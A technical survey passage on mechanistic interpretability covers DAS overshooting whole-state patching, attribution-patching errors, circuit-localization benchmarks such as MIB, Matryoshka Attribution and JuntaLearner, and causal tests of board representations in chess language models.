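In general, let $\Delta = x_s - x_b$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output measure halfway between them. To first order, which means treating the rest of the model as linear over this range, whole-state patching changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. For a complete set of perpendicular directions,

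$$\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta.$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the others add up to a negative number. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. When $w$ and $\Delta$ are 45 degrees apart, as in the two-part example, its effect is 21 percent larger than that of the whole activation. At 80 degrees, its effect is more than three times as large. At 90 degrees, the whole activation has no effect, but the halfway direction still does, and it combines a disconnected part with a dormant one, as in the three-neuron network.

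The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, even after the edit matches the effect of the whole activation, so training tends to find directions close to the halfway direction.

#### Results in fourteen models

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. The effect of DAS was larger than the total effect of the input in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, with models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The median DAS effect in each model was 1.6 to 3.0 times the total effect.

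They then changed only the training loss, so that it penalized deviation from the total effect. Starting from the same initial directions, DAS ended a median of 3 percent away from the total effect. This is good evidence that the excess came from the loss. Larger models had larger excesses, and testing on new names or prompts usually didn't remove them. Before any training, the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction the output depends on also predicted the largest possible effect in thirteen of the models, with a median error of 2 to 6 percent per model.

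Results from the middle of the network are harder to interpret because the information may take several routes. In six smaller models, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region that the change in input could reach. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with one other region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the input's total effect.

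Much of the excess came from changes in attention. A learned direction can make a later head attend to the edited token, even if copying the whole activation would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed the attention weights at their base-run values, 58 percent of the excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90 percent of its effect.

#### The reporting check

They recommend measuring the effect of whole-state patching at the same place as every learned edit. Because some information may matter only in combination, they also patch the place together with one other region of the same layer, and take as the reference whichever setting gives the place the larger effect. They report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, with a confidence interval. If the reference is indistinguishable from zero, they advise against reading the learned effect as evidence that the model uses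 that place. They also repeat the learned edit with attention held fixed.

One of their examples uses a movie review with the words "sweet" and "cherished" in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The source review is negative, and the measure is the logit difference between "terrible" and "great", as a multiple of the input's total effect:

| Place | Whole-state reference | DAS | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
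| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Last activation before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The reference reverses the order given by the DAS column alone, in which "cherished" at layer 10 looks far more important than "sweet" at layer 2. Nearly all of the excess at "cherished" depends on attention, while the excess at the last activation doesn't involve attention.

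The comparison also weakens some published results. DAS scores on CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate information in language models, are a median of 2 to 3 times those of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz interpret this lead as excess effect and as little evidence of how well DAS locates information.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can miss a wrong direction whose effect is the right size. In the three-neuron network, the dormant pathway moves the output exactly as much as the whole activation does. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted exceeds its whole-state reference by 14 percent, although the other evidence still supports it. The reference also requires a source run, which many single-square edits in Othello don't have.

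### Flexible maps from networks to algorithms

DAS searches linear subspaces for an algorithm's intermediate values. A more flexible method could use a nonlinear map to translate an activation into the algorithm's values, swap one of them, and translate the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that with unrestricted maps, a perfect interchange score gives almost no information about the network. As Grant and colleagues describe the argument, a powerful enough nonlinear map can, under certain assumptions, align any algorithm with a network.

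For example, suppose a network correctly adds three numbers $(i, j, k)$, and one of its layers has a different activation for every input. We claim that the network first computes $i + j$ and then adds $k$. We use a lookup table to translate the activation for $(i, j, k)$ into the values $(i + j,\ k,\ i)$.

The table gives $(3, 3, 1)$ for the base input $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(9, 6, 4)$ for the source input $(4, 5, 6)$. Replacing the base's first value with the source's produces $(9, 3, 1)$, which the table translates back into the activation for the input $(1, 8, 3)$. The network outputs 12, as our algorithm predicts.

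We could equally claim that the network first computes $j + k$, using a table with the values $(j + k,\ i,\ j)$. This also gives 12 for a swap between the same two inputs, and it works as well for other pairs. Both algorithms get perfect scores because the table replaces the activation with that of another suitable input, so the experiment doesn't test which sum the network computed first.

This construction works only if the activations distinguish the inputs, since no table can separate two inputs that share an activation. For every swap, some activation must also produce the answer that the algorithm predicts, and the map must be flexible enough to act as the table.

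Checking for off-distribution states wouldn't expose the problem, because every edited activation in this example is natural. The whole-state reference wouldn't expose it either, because the effects are no larger than the model's own.

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as the rotations DAS uses, which rules out arbitrary tables but leaves some ambiguity. If the layer holds only the three inputs as $(i, j, k)$, DAS can swap $i + j$ along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, or $j + k$ along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and get the right answer each time, even though the network has not added any of the inputs yet. Linear maps can also score too well for other reasons. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that such maps sometimes reach a higher interchange accuracy than the network's accuracy on the task, perhaps because the map has learned the task itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore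 require that the network also produce the effect at that place without a learned edit.

Another response is to test the map on inputs it was not trained on, for which a lookup table has no entries. In the dispute over dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues had already asked for separate training and test examples, because they saw generalization as evidence for a more interesting algorithm. The test is necessary, but a powerful map might learn to do the addition itself and generalize perfectly. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network helps to show how much of the effect comes from the map. CausalGym supports using this control, since DAS found effects there at every stage of a model's training, even at initialization.

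### A checklist

1. **Compare with whole-state patching at the same place.** If the learned edit has a much larger effect, report the excess separately. If whole-state patching has no effect, look for a dormant pathway, or for two real contributions that cancel.

2. **Try random directions, with edits of equal size.** Swapping the coordinate along a random direction is too easy a control. In a 768-dimensional activation, the average effect of such a swap is only $1/768$ of the whole-state effect, to first order, so almost any learned direction will beat it. The random edit should instead move the activation as far as the learned edit does. This shows how much the output reacts to any disturbance of that size. It doesn't detect dormant pathways, because the output is by definition sensitive to them.

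3. **Measure outputs that should stay the same.** After replacing the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower, the model should name a different city but continue in the same language. This extends the selectivity test from probes to the model's behavior. A related control trains the same method to produce arbitrary answers and subtracts its score. By this measure, DAS was more selective than whole-state patching on the typical CausalGym task in only two of nine model sizes.

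4. **Use held-out inputs.** Makelov and colleagues tested their directions with new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that DAS could overfit when the training set had few names. Held-out inputs can reveal this kind of overfitting. They can't reveal a dormant pathway that works for every input, and the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 small had passed this test.

5. **Give a confidence interval that accounts for the search.** The usual interval assumes that the researcher chose one edit and one sample size in advance.

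Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals for less orderly experiments. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and gives every run a score between 0 and 1. With $n$ runs chosen in advance, the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. At 95 percent confidence, 100 runs give a margin of 0.14, and a margin of 0.05 takes 738 runs.

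This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. One solution is to replace $\delta$ after $n$ runs with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These values add up to $\delta$ over all $n$, so the intervals hold simultaneously at every stopping point. With this correction, a margin of 0.05 takes about 4,200 runs. Asiaee also describes intervals that adapt to the variance of the scores, which reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30 in experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 small.

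Searching through many candidates requires a separate correction. If we test 500 directions with 95 percent intervals, we can expect up to 25 of the intervals to miss the true value, and the interval for the direction with the largest measured effect is especially likely to be one of them. Dividing $\delta$ by 500 corrects for this, but raises the number of runs needed for a margin of 0.05 from 738 to 1,981 per direction. Alternatively, we can choose the best direction on one set of inputs and measure its effect on another. DAS needs this second approach because it uses gradient descent to search a continuous range of directions, so there is no number of candidates to divide by.

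Asiaee's recovery score counts every value below 0 as 0 and every value above 1 as 1. A learned direction that moves the output three times too far therefore gets a perfect score, and an irrelevant patch with random effects around zero gets a positive average. If the recoveries are known to lie between −1 and 4, we can instead rescale that range to between 0 and 1. This preserves negative effects and effects that are too large, but we then need 25 times as many runs for the same precision.

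## Testing thousands of components

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 feed-forward neurons. Measuring every neuron's effect exactly takes one run per neuron for each pair of inputs. A study with 1,000 pairs would take about 459 million runs, even if each edit covered all token positions at once. Researchers who want to search a whole model therefore estimate the effects from gradients, or train a set of weights that picks out the important components. Both approaches can work with a few thousand passes through the model, but they can rank the components incorrectly.

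### Attribution patching

Suppose we want the effect of replacing one component's activation $x_b$ with $x_s$ from the source run. If the output measure changed in a straight line between the two, its slope in the base run would be enough to predict the result:

$$f(x_s) \approx f(x_b) + \nabla f(x_b) \cdot (x_s - x_b).$$

The sensitivity is $f(x_b) - f(x_s)$, so the estimate is

$$\hat{S} = \nabla f(x_b) \cdot (x_b - x_s).$$

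This method, called attribution patching, is fast because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model. *AtP* (2024) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the components on one pair of inputs. In the Llama example, that means 3,000 passes instead of 459 million.

The estimate fails when the slope in the base run isn't typical of the whole path. Attention is a common place for this to happen. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and $x$ is the attention score of one minus that of the other. The softmax then gives the favored position the weight

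$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose this weight is the output measure, and $x$ is 6 in the base run and −6 in the source run. The weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, so the true sensitivity is 0.995. But at $x = 6$ the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025. Multiplying this slope by the difference of 12 between the two values of $x$ gives an estimate of 0.03, so the score difference appears to have hardly any effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite saturated attention as a known weakness of attribution patching.

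Taking the slope at another point doesn't solve the problem. Halfway along the path, at $x = 0$, the slope is 0.25 and the estimate is 3, about three times the true value.

#### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients use the average slope along the path:

$$S = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x_b + t(x_s - x_b)\big) \cdot (x_b - x_s)\, dt.$$

For one component, with everything else fixed, this is exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice we average over a few points. With five equal steps, the attention example gives:

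| $x$ | 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.026 |

The average slope is 0.082, and multiplying it by 12 gives 0.984, close to the true value of 0.995.

Following a separate path for every component would be slower than making the exact edits, since each path needs several gradient computations and each exact edit needs only a single run. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the time at about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for the attention heads of a model with 8 billion parameters. The version most people use instead moves the model's input from one prompt to the other, typically in five steps, and scores all the components at once. Because all the components change together along this path, a component's score is no longer the exact effect of editing it alone.

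#### Modified backpropagation

Other methods keep the single backward pass but change how it treats nonlinear steps. GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), computes the softmax gradient as if the attention scores were half as far apart. In the attention example, this raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.27. Relevance patching (RelP) treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. It would therefore attribute no effect to the attention score, so it is better suited to studying what information a head moves than which positions it attends to.

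### Errors in real models

An early comparison in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. For the most extreme estimate, the effect leveled off as the edit progressed, so extrapolating from the initial slope overstated it.

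Zhang and Wang measured the errors for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error ran from 7 to 69 percent. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names ranked seventh in importance by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a search that kept only the top 20 would have missed it.

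They trace most of this error to curvature in the layers after the edit. Writing $\delta = x_s - x_b$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, they add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$f(x_s) - f(x_b) \approx \nabla f(x_b) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

Applying this correction in five small steps reduced the error from 20 to 3.5 percent on the John-and-Mary task in Llama-3.1-8B. A single large step can overshoot, and in Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22 to 47 percent. In the attention example, a single step improves the estimate only from 0.03 to 0.21.

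A large second-order term relative to the first-order term can also indicate that an estimate is inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 for this ratio flagged 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 percent of all components, and most of the flags were false alarms. Correcting the estimate with the second-order term seems less useful for single components, because it takes one forward and two backward passes, whereas an exact edit needs only a forward pass.

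Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the estimates for many neurons err in the same direction. They therefore used exact edits to measure a small sample of neurons, drawn evenly from those with high and low estimates, and shifted the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error. They used the remaining exact edits on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact edits per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates.

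The sample of neurons has to be representative. When the median error came from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Errors also recur across prompts, but not reliably enough to correct without checking. A correction learned on some prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on new factual prompts, but raised it by 52 percent on the John-and-Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B.

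Accurate attribution patching estimates in one model are little evidence that the method will be accurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one, estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.95. In the other, changes to directions in the instructions had the largest positive estimated effect, but their exact effect was negative.

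### Learned masks

Gradient estimates score each component as if the others stayed unchanged, so they miss backups and other interactions. Testing every set of components is out of the question, but gradient descent can search for a good set. A learned mask gives each component a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and blends its activations from the two runs:

$$x' = \alpha\, x_b + (1 - \alpha)\, x_s.$$

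A weight of 1 keeps the component and a weight of 0 patches it. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only the weights, with a loss such as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

The task loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is low when the blended run still gives the base answer. The penalty pushes weights toward zero, so a component remains only if it reduces the task loss by more than it adds to the penalty. All the components vary during training, so the result reflects how they work together.

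Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. Each value gives a circuit of one size, so comparing sizes requires a new training run for each one, and the results can depend heavily on the training settings. A larger circuit also may not contain all of a smaller one from a separate run, though Arora and colleagues found that with one common method, differentiable binary masking (DBM), it contained 97 percent of the smaller one on average.

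### The circuit localization benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares such methods on the same models and prompts. Its circuit localization track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. Not every model can do every task, so the track covers 12 combinations of model and task. Each prompt comes with fixed source prompts for patching, and the official leaderboard uses a private test set.

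A method submits a ranking of components, which can be whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked fraction $k$, patches everything else from the source run, and measures the logit difference $m$ between the base and source answers. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit $C_k$ is

$$F(k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

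where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with everything patched. This is the recovery score applied to a whole set of components. The circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\, dk.$$

The benchmark approximates this from ten sizes between 0.1 and 100 percent of the model.

Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. Like other scaled logit differences, it rewards overshooting. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, and scores well above that come from circuits that give the right answer a larger logit advantage than the full model does. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, because sizes from 50 to 100 percent of the model make up half the range, while sizes up to 1 percent make up only a hundredth. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise from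 about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

*MIB* also reports the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between the curve and 1. A lower CMD is better, and overshooting 1 counts against a circuit. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding components that help the model do a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects that CMD can penalize a method for finding components that work against the answer. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness.

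Exact effects don't always produce the best ranking. When *MIB* ranked connections by exact patching on the John-and-Mary task, CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Integrated gradients reached 0.02 on the same Qwen model. Exact patching was run on fewer examples because each one took so long, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also tests one connection at a time, while the benchmark removes many together.

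### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora and colleagues published Matryoshka Attribution in September 2026. It is a learned mask without a separate penalty for size. Each component has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero, and every training step uses a different circuit size:

1. Draw a budget $k$ at random, with every whole number from 1 to one less than the number of components equally likely.
2. Draw a base input and a source input.
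3. Find the constant $c_k$ for which the weights $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ add up to $k$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.
4. Run the model on the base input, blending each component's newly computed output with its source value according to $\alpha_i$.
5. Compute the loss and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

The weights in the third step are a soft version of picking the top $k$ components. With three components that have scores of 2, 0 and −2, they are:

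| Score | Weight with $k = 1$ | Weight with $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Raising the budget raises every weight and keeps their order, so one training run gives a ranking for all sizes. The circuits fit inside one another like Russian nesting dolls, hence the name. Training minimizes the expected loss over budgets and input pairs:

$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_{k,\,b,\,s'}\big[\mathcal{L}(\text{output with weights } \sigma(s + c_k))\big],$$

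where $b$ and $s'$ are the base and source inputs. For the benchmark, the loss is the negative of the logit difference between the base and source answers.

This method is closely related to integrated gradients. When all the scores are zero, every component has the same weight $k/N$, where $N$ is the number of components, so choosing the budget at random samples points between the source run and the base run. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of ordinary gradient descent gives, on average, integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, minus the average over components. Later steps differ because components with high scores stay closer to their base values, and the gradients then measure what the other components add to those.

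#### Benchmark results

On the official leaderboard, Matryoshka Attribution had an average CPR of 5.6 for circuits made of connections, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led in every combination of model and task, by 46 to 343 percent.

The method does lead on this measure, but its training objective is very close to the measure. Averaging the logit difference over uniformly drawn budgets gives the area under the faithfulness curve, apart from the scaling and the soft weights. A CPR of 5.6 also means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favored the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model did, probably because they left out connections that work against the answer. The high score resembles the inflated effects of DAS, whose usual loss also rewards overshooting.

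To address the flaws in CPR, Arora and colleagues introduced compactness. It uses interchange accuracy, here the share $A(k)$ of cases in which the circuit still ranks the base answer above the source answer, and averages it on a logarithmic scale of circuit size:

$$\text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1} \sum_i (\log k_{i+1} - \log k_i)\, \frac{A(k_i) + A(k_{i+1})}{2}.$$

Overshooting does not raise the score. The range from 0.1 to 1 percent of the model counts as much as the range from 10 to 100 percent. The table gives average scores on the benchmark's validation set for rankings of heads and feed-forward blocks.

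| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| GIM | 100–1,000 | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Learned mask (DBM) | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Exact patching, by noising | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

(The count is of forward passes for exact patching and backward passes for the rest.)

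Matryoshka Attribution's large lead over integrated gradients nearly disappears in the last column. For connections, its compactness was lower, at 0.83 against 0.93. Drawing small budgets more often raised compactness to 0.92–0.94, depending on the optimizer, but lowered CPR from 6.6 to 5.9–6.3. The method still looks like a good choice for ranking heads and blocks, since it did at least as well as the alternatives in only 500 passes. Results for a single task can depend on the random seed. For Llama on the harder science questions, CPR averaged 2.50 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.43.

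GIM's results show that a method can estimate effects poorly and still rank useful components near the top, so the purpose of a ranking matters. GIM did far better than attribution patching here, but Zhang and Wang found that its estimates of individual heads' effects were significantly less accurate in 12 of 13 tests.

#### Agreement with other rankings

Matryoshka Attribution's rankings mostly agreed with those of the stronger methods, including exact patching, learned masks and a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. Its rankings differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly for feed-forward blocks rather than attention heads. On several arithmetic tasks in Llama, two attention heads that earlier research had identified as important for arithmetic also ranked near the top. The agreement among the stronger methods is encouraging but isn't independent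 confirmation, because most of them compare the same pairs of runs using the same logit difference.

### JuntaLearner

A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) presented a competing method, JuntaLearner, which learns to find the sets of components whose removal does the most damage. It samples large sets first, then smaller ones, patches in each set's activations from the source run, and raises the scores of components in the most damaging sets. It can also hold some later components at their original values so that backup components cannot compensate.

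Holding some components fixed can reverse the ranking of others. In GPT-2 small, patching the main heads that copy the right name lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while patching their backups lowered it by 0.74. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over many sets, with some later components held fixed, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Circuits are evaluated partly by removal. One measure divides the damage from patching the circuit by the damage from patching every candidate component. Another subtracts the average damage the same edit does to other tasks, so that a circuit doesn't score well just by containing parts needed for every task. On the benchmark's public test set, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the published Matryoshka Attribution circuits on both measures and on CMD. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, the Matryoshka Attribution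 circuits overshot the full model considerably, which CPR rewards and CMD penalizes.

Matryoshka Attribution has the better record on CPR, but JuntaLearner is probably better for finding the components that the intact model needs for a particular task. The same caution applies to both results, since JuntaLearner's training objective closely resembles its removal measure.

### When to confirm a ranking with exact edits

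An approximate ranking is enough to decide where to look next, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend attribution patching to speed up this exploration. Claiming that a particular head or neuron affects a prediction requires an exact edit. Exact edits are practical once the list is short, since editing 50 components on 1,000 pairs takes 50,000 patched runs. The most important components to check are those near the cutoff, those that act through saturated attention, and any whose sign matters to the conclusion.

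The number of exact edits needed varies widely between tasks. Zhang and colleagues worked out how many of the 14,336 neurons in a Gemma-2-9B layer they had to measure, starting with those with the largest estimates, to bring the total error down to 1 percent of the total effect. Choosing the right verb form took 32 neurons, while recalling facts took 5,664.

Measuring only the highest-ranked components exposes false positives but misses important components that were ranked too low, so we can also edit a random sample of the low-ranked ones. If 300 randomly chosen neurons all have negligible effects, we can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the low-ranked neurons have larger effects. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, that could still be more than 140 neurons, so a sample can support a claim that important omissions are rare, but it can't rule them out.

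Testing a claim about a whole circuit still requires joint edits, both of the circuit and of everything outside it. For a learned mask, these edits should use weights of exactly 0 or 1. A weight of 0.7 gives a component an activation partway between its values in two runs, which the model might never produce on an ordinary input.

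## Chess models and the dispute over whether the decoded board is used

Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes its moves in nearly the way the rules require. The evidence from chess models seems to conflict. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, deleted pieces from the board that probes decoded from a model, and the model's moves changed to fit. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and conclude that in most of them the decoded board has no causal role in the prediction. Comparing the layers they studied resolves most of the conflict.

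### Deleting a piece

Karvonen trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models read games one character at a time, as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and more than 99.5 percent of their moves are legal. Linear probes identified the contents of each square (one of six piece types in either color, or nothing) with 99.1 and 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent on untrained networks.

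To test whether the models use this board, Karvonen picked a piece the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. He subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, without changing the text of the game. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they would be legal without the pawn. The table gives the results for 5,000 positions.

| Model | Edit | Legal on the original board (%) | Legal on the altered board (%) |
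|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers | Piece deleted | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers | Piece deleted | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The unedited models made legal moves on the altered board only about 41 percent of the time, because they usually moved the missing piece. The edited 16-layer model made more moves that were legal on the altered board than on the original one, so at least 6.6 percent of its moves were legal only with the piece gone, such as moving the queen to c2. Without the edit, that share was at most about 0.1 percent. This suggests that the edit did more than make the missing piece's moves unlikely, which could have raised the legal-move rate without the model treating the square as empty.

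Some of the remaining 8 percent of failures probably come from spillover. In one example, the edit erased the pawn on c2 but also made the other pawns less distinct to the probe. The strength of the edit also matters. When Karvonen tried many strengths for each move to find one that worked, about 98 percent of moves were legal. This is an upper limit, because the search requires knowing which moves are legal. Davis and Sukthankar found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* that edits to a chess model have to be weaker for longer inputs, so no single strength suits every position.

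### Editing the players' estimated skill

Estimating the players' skill also helps a model predict human moves. A probe on the 16-layer model distinguished players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the average activation over 2,000 low-skill games from the average over 2,000 high-skill games, then added the resulting direction to the models' activations, or subtracted it, while they played the engine Stockfish at its lowest level. Draws count as half a win.

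| Model and starting position | Win rate, no edit (%) | Skill raised (%) | Skill lowered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

General damage to the model could also lower the win rate, although more than 98 percent of moves stayed legal. The increases in win rate are better evidence, because damage wouldn't make a model play better. They were largest after random openings, and the skill probe classified 99.4 percent of those games as low-skill. The unedited model was probably predicting weak moves because the game so far looked like weak players had played it.

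### Attacking the probe

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether a legal game can lead a model to predict an illegal move. They used six sets of games, three of random legal moves and three of games played by people or engines, including the Lichess games that Karvonen had used. On each set they trained four models, two to predict the next token and two to spread probability evenly over all legal continuations. They trained one model of each pair jointly with a board probe.

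In each test game, an attacker played legal moves as white and the model replied as black. The illegal-move attack chose the move that made some illegal reply most likely. The board attack chose the move that most increased the probe's error, on the reasoning that a model that relies on the decoded board should make mistakes when the probe does. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against three of the next-token models. An attack also counted as successful if the model wrongly predicted that the game was over.

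| Training games | Illegal-move attack (%) | Board attack (%) | Random moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 99.6 | 88.6 | 95.4 |
| 10 million random | 97.2 | 54.1 | 67.3 |
| 16 million from Lichess | about 38.5 | about 6 | 10.7 |

The illegal-move attack searches directly for the outcome that counts as success, so its higher success rate is little evidence about whether the model uses the decoded board. More surprisingly, the board attack did worse than random moves, even though it made the probe less accurate.

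This is partly because random play gave the models more chances to fail. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, games lasted 107 moves on average with random play and 44 with the board attack. In Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown of successes by type, the board attack forced an illegal move in 13.4 percent of games against this model, and random play did so in 9.3 percent. The board attack also forced illegal moves more often than random play against 10 of the other 11 models trained on random games, though in one case the difference was negligible. The breakdown leaves many of random play's successes unclassified, so the comparison is inconclusive, but the board attack seems more effective than its totals suggest.

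Balogh and Jelasity give three further arguments. First, the gradients of the probe's loss and the predictor's loss were almost perpendicular. Second, when the board attack produced an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the decoded board too, so a misread board hadn't caused it. In the four Lichess models, only 2 to 19 percent of these illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. Third, training a probe jointly with the Lichess next-token model raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0 to almost 100 percent, but the share of legal moves stayed at 99.8 percent.

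### Why the last layer is a poor place to look

All of these probes read the last layer, just before the model computes its output, and Balogh and Jelasity edited no activations. A board could control the prediction and still fail their tests. For example, suppose the residual stream holds two numbers. A middle layer writes the state of a square into the first, giving $(b, 0)$. A later layer adds $2b$ to the second, giving $(b, 2b)$, and the model outputs the second number.

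A probe on the last layer can read $b$ perfectly from the first number. The probe's gradient points along $(1, 0)$ and the output's gradient points along $(0, 1)$, so they are perpendicular. Changing the first number at the last layer has no effect on the output. But changing $b$ from 1 to −1 at the middle layer changes the output from 2 to −2.

We would also expect perpendicular gradients by default. The average cosine similarity in the 24 models was between 0 and 0.034, and two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.036, positive or negative. An average near zero could even come from large positive and negative values that cancel out.

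Karvonen's edits to one layer at a time fit this explanation. These are the results for the 8-layer model, which scored 41.0 percent without an edit:

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board (%) | Change from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

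An edit at the last layer of Karvonen's model had almost no effect, so a study of that layer alone would have found no causal role for the board either. Late-layer edits also fail in Othello models, and Chawla and colleagues note that an edit just before the output can't change the earlier computation.

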